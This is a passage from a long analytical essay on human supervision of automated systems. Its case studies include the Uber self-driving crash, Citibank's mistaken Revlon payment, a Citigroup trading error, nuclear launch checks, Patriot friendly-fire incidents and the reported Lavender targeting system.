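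Bainbridge cites research showing that when almost nothing happens on a display, even highly motivated people stop watching it effectively after about half an hour. Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes. The experiments on automated aids also found that people check a machine less when it seldom fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

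That doesn't fully explain her conduct. The show was already playing before she reached a public road, so half an hour of boredom on that trip can't have made her start it. Months of uneventful trips might have persuaded her that watching was safe, which is roughly the NTSB's explanation. But a driver who sets up a distraction in advance is in a different position from one whose mind wanders despite her efforts.

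Bainbridge recommends an alarm for rare events that someone must notice quickly. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, nobody should build the process. Uber did nearly the opposite when it switched off the Volvo's automatic response, delayed its own by a second, and relied on a person during that second.

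This is a reason not to rely on people for split-second rescues, but not to do without them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the variability of human performance is an asset and that few of the usual safeguards would work without it. Human drivers often see pedestrians crossing in the wrong place, and Uber's operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

Vasquez lacked what the engineer Mica Endsley called *situation awareness*, which requires a person to perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact but failed at the other two steps. Vasquez could probably have done both in an instant, but she hadn't noticed the pedestrian.

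Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, attribute the loss of situation awareness to poor vigilance, changes in the feedback people get, and the shift from doing a task to watching it. In an experiment with an automated navigation task, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores a possible remedy, in which the person and the machine share the task so that the person stays involved. The driver of Uber's car had no physical task except to keep her hands and feet ready.

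In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to in a non-urgent situation. Zhang and colleagues later analyzed 129 studies and found that people responded faster in urgent situations, and more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road.

Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took control three seconds after the system announced that it was disengaging. Even a response that fast would have been far too slow for an alert that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The Volvo's warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, might also have come slightly too late for her to stop the car, but its automatic brakes could work without her. Response times like this measure only how quickly a driver takes hold of the controls, and a driver who has just looked up may grab the wheel before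 she knows which way to turn it.

### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years.

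Before the crash, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish already had a term for this pattern, the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even though that person had only limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

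One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators made bad decisions based on misleading readings, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't think operators always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed its software. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced it by the time the public heard about it.

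The Tempe case fits her account in some ways. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. Nobody faced charges for delaying the braking, removing the second person or leaving the camera footage unwatched, and Vasquez had made none of those decisions. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was inevitable with only one employee in the car.

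The prosecutor answered that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had also given her the job of logging events, but she wasn't doing that at the time. The prosecutor's argument is strong, and "limited control" describes her position less well than that of the operators at Three Mile Island. They lacked a reading they needed, while Vasquez only had to look up. She knew the rule about phones, and her control was limited only in the last second or so, after several seconds in which she could have stopped the car.

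But Vasquez's breach of duty doesn't determine how much blame others deserve. A company that has caught 18 operators using their phones has good reason to expect another to do the same, and prosecuting that person doesn't make the next driver's job easier. Elish's idea is more useful here for describing who faced criminal punishment than for defending Vasquez.

It also works less well outside the criminal courts. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and the NTSB published a long account of the company's failings. The technology did not look faultless after that. Uber redesigned much of its system and in 2020 announced the sale of its self-driving unit.

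### Supervisors of driverless cars since the crash

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. If the system had been in the car in Tempe, Vasquez would have set it off about 23 minutes before the crash, when she looked at the console for 26.5 seconds.

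Elish reports that Google's engineers decided they couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing a difficult situation back to a person, and changed the aim of their project. The project's successor, Waymo, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When one of its cars encounters a confusing situation, such as a blocked lane, it can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo says the worker gives advice while the car's software continues to drive. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and in January 2026 it announced rides without one.

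Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars. Each assistant covers more than 40 cars, so they can't watch the road for every car as a safety driver is supposed to. They also don't have to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, because they respond only when a car sends a request. The weakness is that the car has to detect its own difficulty. Uber's software didn't register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, which was far too late to ask anyone for help.

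## Three approvals of a mistaken bank payment

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car. Citibank required three people to approve a payment before sending it. On 11 August 2020, all three approved a transfer of about $900 million that the bank had not meant to make.

The parties to the lawsuit that followed disputed few of the facts. Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2d Cir. 2022). The bank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders.

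### What the three approvers saw

Revlon wanted to pay its lenders $7.8 million in interest. A few lenders were also swapping their shares of the loan for a newer one, so Citibank had to rebuild the loan in its records without them. The easiest way to do this in Flexcube, the bank's loan software, was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off. The interest would go to the lenders, and the principal, the $894 million Revlon still owed, would go to a "wash account" inside the bank.

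Flexcube sent payments out of the bank unless the user changed the default. Citibank's manual told staff to keep the principal in the bank by entering the wash account in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. All three people who handled the payment believed that filling in PRINCIPAL was enough.

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. A *maker* entered the payment, a *checker* reviewed it and an *approver* gave final consent. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

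The maker filled in only the PRINCIPAL field. In *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a screen on which the user had clearly directed the principal to an internal account, which seemed to confirm what the maker believed. He emailed the checker that the principal was going to the wash account. The checker agreed and sent the approver much the same description. The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

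As the checker completed the last steps, Flexcube warned him that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning gave no amount. He expected $7.8 million in interest to leave the bank, so he would have expected this warning even with the correct settings. He clicked "YES", and about $902 million went out.

Within about an hour, the maker sent the checker the transaction records, including screenshots that listed both the interest and the $894 million under "Amount Paid". The maker noticed nothing wrong because he assumed that the larger sum had been paid into the wash account.

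### Three people with one belief

Suppose three checkers each miss 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same error 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so eight out of 1,000 errors get through. But if they miss errors because they all hold the same wrong belief, they miss the same ones, and 200 get through, as many as with one checker.

Most real teams are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of each person's misses come from a shared belief and the rest are independent. Of 1,000 errors, all three people miss 50 because of the shared belief. Each person also misses 150 of the other 950, but only about four of those get past all three. In total, about 54 errors get through, nearly seven times what the bank would expect from three independent checkers. A fourth person with the same belief would reduce that only to about 51.

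Nobody knows what these shares were at Citibank. But anyone who thought PRINCIPAL was enough could have inspected the settings carefully and still approved this payment. In the catch rate, *d* was close to zero for all three approvers, so giving any of them more authority to refuse would have made no difference.

The checker found the mistake himself the next morning. At around nine he began a routine comparison of the money that had left the bank with the money that should have left, and quickly saw a very large discrepancy. The evening before, he had judged the payment by its settings, which he misunderstood. Now he was looking at the amounts, and he could see those were wrong without understanding the settings.

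Citibank needed to compare outgoing funds with incoming funds before the money left, not add a fourth approver. Revlon had sent the bank the money for the interest, so the comparison would have shown a gap of $894 million, whatever anyone believed about Flexcube.

The shared belief lasted for several hours after the mistaken payment was discovered. The approver first suspected a technical fault and warned his team in an email headed "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work". He learned only later that day that the software had worked as the manual described and that his team had left two fields unset.

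### Getting the money back

At about 2:25 that afternoon, Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal. Managers acting for around 200 of them sent back roughly $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million.

The lenders had a strong motive to refuse to return the money. Revlon appeared to be deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Returning $500 million in cash would leave them with claims on Revlon that they could sell for perhaps $100 million to $150 million.

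Judge Park (2022) explains in a separate opinion in *In re: Citibank* that the law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake. But under an exception called *discharge for value*, a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt may keep it if the creditor did nothing to mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court adopted this rule in 1991, partly so that businesses could treat a wire transfer as final.

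In February 2021 the trial judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that the lenders could keep the money. The payments exactly matched what Revlon owed each lender. He also thought it reasonable for the lenders to believe that Citibank, one of the world's most sophisticated banks, would not send nearly $1 billion by accident.

The Second Circuit overturned the judgment in September 2022, for two reasons. One was that the lenders had enough warning signs to make a prudent investor suspicious:

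- Citibank had given no advance notice of an early repayment, though the loan agreement required it.
- Revlon did not seem to have anything like $900 million.
- Revlon could have bought back at least some of the loan far more cheaply on the market.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors in order to avoid having to repay this loan early.

The court held that a prudent investor with something to lose would have telephoned Citibank, and none of the ten managers had. The court's other reason was that the loan was not due for another three years, so the lenders were not yet entitled to the money. Park would have decided the case on that point alone, according to the LSTA, the loan market's trade association.

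In December 2022, 28 months after the payment, all ten managers reached an agreement with the bank. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the bank had by then recovered about three quarters of the mistaken payments.

When the approver wrote "please proceed", he could not have known whether the payment was reversible. Two courts later looked at the same facts and disagreed. If the team had made the same mistake on the day the loan fell due, the transfer would have been technically identical, but the lenders would have had a much better claim to keep it.

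A right to recover money is also worth little if the recipient no longer has it. Furman froze the disputed funds within days of the first lawsuit. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Citigroup asked for the freeze to continue after it lost the trial because it feared the money would be hard to recover once the managers had distributed it to their clients. When a bank decides how carefully to check a payment, it would do well to treat the payment as irreversible if getting the money back would take the recipient's goodwill or a court order.

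### The London share sale

Citigroup made another very large mistake on 2 May 2022, this time at its London trading firm. Only one person entered and confirmed the order, but the software showed that person hundreds of warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks.

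The trader did check the total, but in a field that displayed the wrong number. That field should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price, and the field showed only the trader's own entry with a minus sign. The result, −58,000,000, was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total.

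A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The full list ran to about 40 screenfuls. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the other British regulator that fined the firm, 65 of the warnings were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, which dismissed all the soft blocks at once.

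One of the soft blocks concerned the size of the whole order and might have been the most useful, but it could not show a figure without the price feed. A final box showed the remaining order as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK". Flexcube's warning might have worked better if it had included an amount, though this trader was shown one and still went ahead.

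Automatic controls stopped most of the order.

| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended part of it after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still be sold until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

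The hard blocks applied to any single stock whose order exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trading system rejected the seven orders only because some data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in all, including some from orders the system later suspended. The firm lost $48 million, and an index of European shares briefly fell just over 4 per cent.

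No hard block applied to the order's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA found that a similar limit in London would have cancelled the whole order.

The firm also had a team that normally monitored these orders, but it was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the sale began. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't act on them. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news to find out why. A separate monitoring team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

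The trader found the error first, as the checker had at Citibank. Eleven minutes after placing the order, the trader looked at a different program that tracked the firm's overall risk. It showed a position that was $800 million in the wrong direction and growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, saw the mistake and cancelled it about three minutes later. Part of the order could still be cancelled because the selling algorithm was spreading it over the whole day.

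### Why automation bias does not explain these mistakes

No AI gave advice in either case, and automation bias explains little of what went wrong. At Citibank, the three people gave the software the wrong instructions because they misunderstood a form. The software hadn't recommended sending the principal to the lenders. They also didn't trust the software too much, since the approver blamed Flexcube before he suspected his own team. Training about overreliance on computers probably wouldn't have taught them about the FRONT and FUND fields.

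The London trader overrode hundreds of automated warnings, which seems closer to approval fatigue and is nearly the opposite of automation bias. The closest thing to automation bias was the trader's trust in the faulty value field. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a trader on the same desk had closed a pop-up that turned out to matter in November 2020, and explained that traders often got it. An internal audit in August 2020 had already found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

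Most remedies for mistakes like these are changes to software and procedure. Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, called the Revlon payment a "massive unforced error" and gave examples of manual processes the bank needed to automate, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. If the wash account were automated, staff would not have to remember three fields, but whoever wrote the program would have to understand them.

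Eleven days after the sale, the firm added a hard block in London on orders with a total value above $4 billion, which would have stopped the order of 2 May. But that limit is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, and a mistaken order for $3 billion could pass it. If none of the limits on individual stocks caught that order either, the firm would again depend on a trader reading the warnings.

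## Missile crews, air defence and approved strikes

The three people who approved Citibank's payment all misunderstood the same form, so the second and third approvals added little. The US Air Force also requires more than one person to launch a nuclear missile, but the second officer is there to stop the first from launching without an order. Neither officer has the job of deciding whether the order is a good one.

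### Two keys and five crews

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how an order reaches the missiles. The president calls a military command centre and proves his identity with a code printed on a plastic card. The centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. This can take as little as a minute. Crews in underground launch centres then open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the order is authentic.

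The two officers in a crew must turn their keys at the same moment. In Delta One, a launch centre that is now part of a historic site, the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person couldn't turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. A crew casts one vote by turning its keys, and a launch needs two. The second can come from another crew or an airborne command centre.

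Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon. The rule seems well suited to that purpose. An officer who wanted to start a war would need a colleague's help, the unlocking codes and a second vote from somewhere else.

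The rule also gives each officer a veto over their own crew's vote, but the voting system makes that veto weak. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five crews. Knight-Boyle points out that if all six officers in three crews refused to turn their keys, the other two crews could still launch the missiles with their two votes. To stop the launch, at least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse, and even then an airborne command centre might supply the missing vote.

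If each of the ten officers independently had a one-in-five chance of refusing, both officers in a given crew would turn their keys 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and at least two of the five crews would do so about 94 per cent of the time. This redundancy presumably exists so that a squadron can still launch after an attack has destroyed some of its launch centres, but it equally allows a launch when some officers refuse.

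The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) calls for measures to prevent deliberate launches, except under emergency war orders. A president misled by a false alarm could send an order with exactly the same codes as a president responding to a real attack. Crew members oversee each other, but they have almost no information about why an order was issued, so they can't tell the difference and only carry out the order.

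In *Loose Cannons*, former launch officer Bruce Blair (2020) recalls a real alert in Montana while Richard Nixon was president. Around midnight, he and his crewmate received a message from the Pentagon to prepare to fire. They took out their keys, strapped themselves into their chairs to brace for Soviet warheads, and waited. Hundreds of hours in simulators had taught them to expect a launch order next. Such training makes a crew quick but gives them little practice at doubting an order.

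### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to be a launch officer. He was satisfied with the checks on the crews, but when his class discussed pre-emptive strikes, he noticed that nobody had mentioned any check on the president. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), he recalls that he asked his instructor about this after class, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

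Hering wrote that he would turn his key if ordered to, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be relying on blind faith in one man's judgment. The Air Force took him out of training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him he had no need to know the answer. He lost his security clearance and a promotion to lieutenant colonel, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the Air Force, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011).

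General Russell Dougherty, who led Strategic Air Command, said he had examined the record and found that Hering attached a condition whenever he promised to turn his key, such as that he thought the order was legal or morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false, and that he had only wanted to hear that some check existed higher up.

If Dougherty was right, the Air Force had a reasonable case for removing him. Sonya McMullen, a launch officer from 1997 to 2001, told Radiolab that nuclear deterrence works only if the other side believes the United States will respond. Another problem is that an officer underground who refuses orders by instinct cannot tell bad orders from good ones, so he would be about as likely to stop either. In catch-rate terms, he would be willing to stop an order (a high *s*) but unable to recognise a bad one (a low *d*).

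If Hering was right, the question is who else in the system could recognise a bad order and stop it. The best candidates are the senior officers who receive the president's call. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to ask for a nuclear strike, he would want to know what was going on and why they were having the conversation. With no attack under way, there would be time to bring in other advisers. Officers also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order.

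When Radiolab put Hering's question to William Perry, defence secretary under Bill Clinton, he said that a president could consult the defence secretary but didn't have to, and that nobody had the right to countermand the decision. The US Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to a refusal.

These accounts are more compatible than they may seem. The senior officers can question any order and must refuse an illegal one, but they have no authority to refuse a lawful order that is unwise. Greg Weaver, another former official whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, worries less about a president who suddenly goes mad than about one who behaves erratically during a war, when more orders would be lawful. If missiles seem to be incoming, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide, which leaves little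 time for anyone to question an order.

In 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, was so worried about Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to check any nuclear launch order with him or the secretary of state, though Knight-Boyle notes that they would not have been obliged to. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman have proposed a formal version of this check, in which the defence secretary would certify that an order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal, except when the country was under attack. This would add real oversight to the process. Knight-Boyle objects that officials might disagree about whether an attack was under way, and that the proposal would in practice let unelected people veto an elected president.

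### Stanislav Petrov's doubts

Someone can also check the warning that might lead to a launch order. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow. A siren went off and a red screen showed the word "launch". Within minutes the system reported four more American missiles and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Petrov's job was to register missile launches and report them to his superiors.

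Petrov described his reasons for doubt in interviews, including one in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Operators watching for missiles by other means told him they had seen none, though his instructions were to go by the computer. He found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks so cleanly. He also doubted that a nuclear war would start with only five missiles, because he had learned to expect hundreds.

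Petrov also knew the system well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his working time improving its software, and the Soviet Union had put it into service the year before, although it wasn't fully ready. An officer who knew the system only from the manual might have trusted the word "highest" more.

Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that he was right at 50–50. Twenty-three minutes after the call, when nothing had exploded, he knew he was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*).

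Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, could decide only what to tell his superiors. He could neither launch a missile nor stop a launch. The computer also sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed this one before the political leadership had to decide. Soviet forces at the time planned to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, so a satellite warning would at most have led to preparations. The BBC's description of a retaliatory strike as almost certain therefore seems too strong.

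Petrov's judgment was still valuable. He believed that nobody above him would have contradicted him if he had confirmed the attack, and nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done with a confirmed report. He was also better placed to check than a launch crew is, because he had information that didn't come from the satellites, understood how they could fail, and had superiors who could ask for more evidence.

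It is less clear that the Soviet system deserves credit for this. Petrov thought his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey, would have passed the alarm on. The army praised him, then interrogated him and reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook. The next duty officer could easily have concluded it was safer to report whatever the computer showed.

The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) presents Petrov as someone who could pause, question a machine and stop what it had started. It argues that people who supervise today's automated systems usually can't, partly because those systems act in milliseconds. Military crews had already run short of time in 2003, using a system much older than modern AI.

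### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects in the sky with radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those that seem hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The U.S. Army confirmed that three people died in the shootdowns.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an electronic signal to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's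 two airmen.

The crew had followed the rules. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. With the invoices in Owen's storage system, a needless refusal cost only a fee. Here, wrongly firing and wrongly waiting were both irreversible mistakes, so "when in doubt, stop" would not have been a safe rule.

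Britain's board of inquiry found many contributory causes, most of them in place before the minute began.

| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Rules of engagement | They were not strong enough to prevent the crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
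| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
| Communications | The battery's equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace |
| Identification codes | The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes it could have used to recognise the aircraft |
| The Tornado's transponder | It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about |
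| Flight routes | Planners had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account |

The faulty transponder contributed to both the missing reply and the symbol on the display, because the system's classification already took the lack of a reply into account. The missing reply therefore did not independently confirm the classification, though it must have looked to the crew as if it did. The board thought that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

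The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance across the whole Iraq campaign. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But it also found that the system operated largely automatically and was designed for heavy missile attacks. The campaign involved nine such ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

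With so many friendly aircraft, a very low error rate can still do a lot of harm. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which might look excellent in a test report. But Patriot engaged only nine missiles and those two aircraft, so two of its 11 engagements were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory also puts friendly fire at 18 per cent of engagements, and reports that the general in charge found this unacceptable. A crew would probably have trusted the system if told that it misclassified one flight in 20,000, but might have looked harder for reasons not to fire if told that nearly one in five of its engagements would hit their own side.

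Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that operators lose skills they seldom use.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in perceived self-defence. So the operators were not blamed in the way Rafaela Vasquez was after the Uber crash. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

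The last part of that recommendation is essential. A Patriot crew that had to approve every launch, with the same display and the same minute to decide, would probably have approved this one. In *Patriot Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, a specialist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years writes that he has become less optimistic about automated weapons, and warns that the part left to people can be hard to prepare for and perform.

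### Twenty seconds for each target

A Patriot crew has to decide quickly because a missile may be about to hit them. Officers approving a list of people to attack usually face no such deadline, so if they approve names within seconds, it is because somebody has decided how fast they should work.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* into Lavender, a computer system that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender used AI to rate how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

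According to these officers, the army allowed them to treat Lavender's lists of junior suspects almost as orders, without looking at the intelligence behind each name. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The armed groups were thought to have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

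The sources also said that the army checked a few hundred names by hand before it approved this use of the system, and found that about 90 per cent were correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Some of the reported errors involved men who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and checking that the target was a man would not catch these errors.

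On this account, the officers had the formal authority to reject a name, but with 20 seconds and no underlying intelligence, they had almost no way to find a wrong one. Someone above them had already accepted an error rate of about one in ten. That decision determined how many innocent people would be on the list and had far more effect than anything an officer could do.

The Israeli army denied the central claims in a statement to *The Guardian*, which published the officers' accounts on the same day. The army said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and make sure the target met the conditions of international law and the army's own rules.

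The two accounts are partly compatible. An army can require an independent examination of every target while officers under pressure do something much quicker, just as Poland's client advisors were officially allowed to override but some of their managers forbade it. But the accounts contradict each other on what Lavender does and whether the army permitted the shortcut.

Much of this remains unverified. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of his own work, so it isn't a measured average. *The Guardian* received the testimony from Abraham, so its article is not separate confirmation. Nobody outside the army has published the system's records, the results of the hand check, or a count of the attacks that relied on it. A log of how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected would resolve much of the uncertainty.

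Other armed forces acknowledge using AI to help choose targets. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition software had helped find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. She said a person checked the output at every step that involved AI. Without knowing what those people saw and how often they disagreed with the software, outsiders can't tell whether they worked more like Owen or the officer with 20 seconds.

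The use of such tools has kept growing. In an exercise reported in 2025, the US Air Force paired people with AI systems to speed up the steps from finding a target to attacking it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes Air Force officials as saying the software was there to support the human in the decision loop, not to replace them. A faster process gives that person more decisions each hour, so each decision gets less time unless the force adds staff.

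### Human approval of every attack

Many people respond to these cases by calling for a rule that a person must approve every attack. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and Brian Burridge, a British air marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, argued that the person at the end of the chain should make the final assessment, using rational judgment. The rule would also make it easier to hold someone responsible, and it would limit how fast an army could attack, since people can approve only so many targets in a day.

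Those are real advantages, but the rule doesn't set a minimum for how good the approval must be. The Patriot crew decided to fire, and the Israeli officers authorised the attacks they described. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, similarly objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for how much a person must contribute.

He also argues that whether a person is in the loop depends on which process is being considered. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop for driving the car, because she steers and decides when to switch the system on. But she is on the loop for keeping a safe distance from the car in front, because the system does that by itself while she watches. Similarly, the Patriot crew were in the loop for firing, but the software had already classified the Tornado as a missile.

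Official American policy has avoided the phrase "human in the loop" for most weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The amount of human judgment can therefore vary by weapon, which makes sense because a ship's defence against incoming missiles leaves less time for it than a planned air strike does. However, a standard that depends on the word "appropriate" is hard for an outsider to enforce.

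The United States has been more specific about nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli cites, prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Such a rule would keep people in jobs like Petrov's and Hering's without distinguishing between the two, although only Petrov had grounds to judge what was in front of him.

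DiNapoli would replace the "human in the loop" standard with "meaningful human control", which people could exercise at several stages of a system's development and use. He argues that the Pentagon already applies something like this standard to targeting, though in a disjointed way.

### Control by design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that a person's last-minute veto is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because time is short and information is poor. This is his own view, not the US Army's.

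In Santoro's main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They might look at how it is moving or how close it is to a known danger. If those clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, he argues, designers can build them into a model. If the soldier is instead relying on intuition under stress, that intuition is a poor basis for deciding who dies.

He also points out that any way of choosing targets must balance two errors, attacking a harmless van and letting a dangerous one through. Reducing one usually increases the other. Santoro thinks commanders, lawyers and political leaders should decide in advance how much of each error to accept, so that the balance doesn't depend on each soldier's nerves. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing each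 output.

The Patriot inquiries give him considerable support. The criteria, the training, the missing equipment and the flight routes were all problems that somebody could have corrected before the war, but not in the one minute the crew had.

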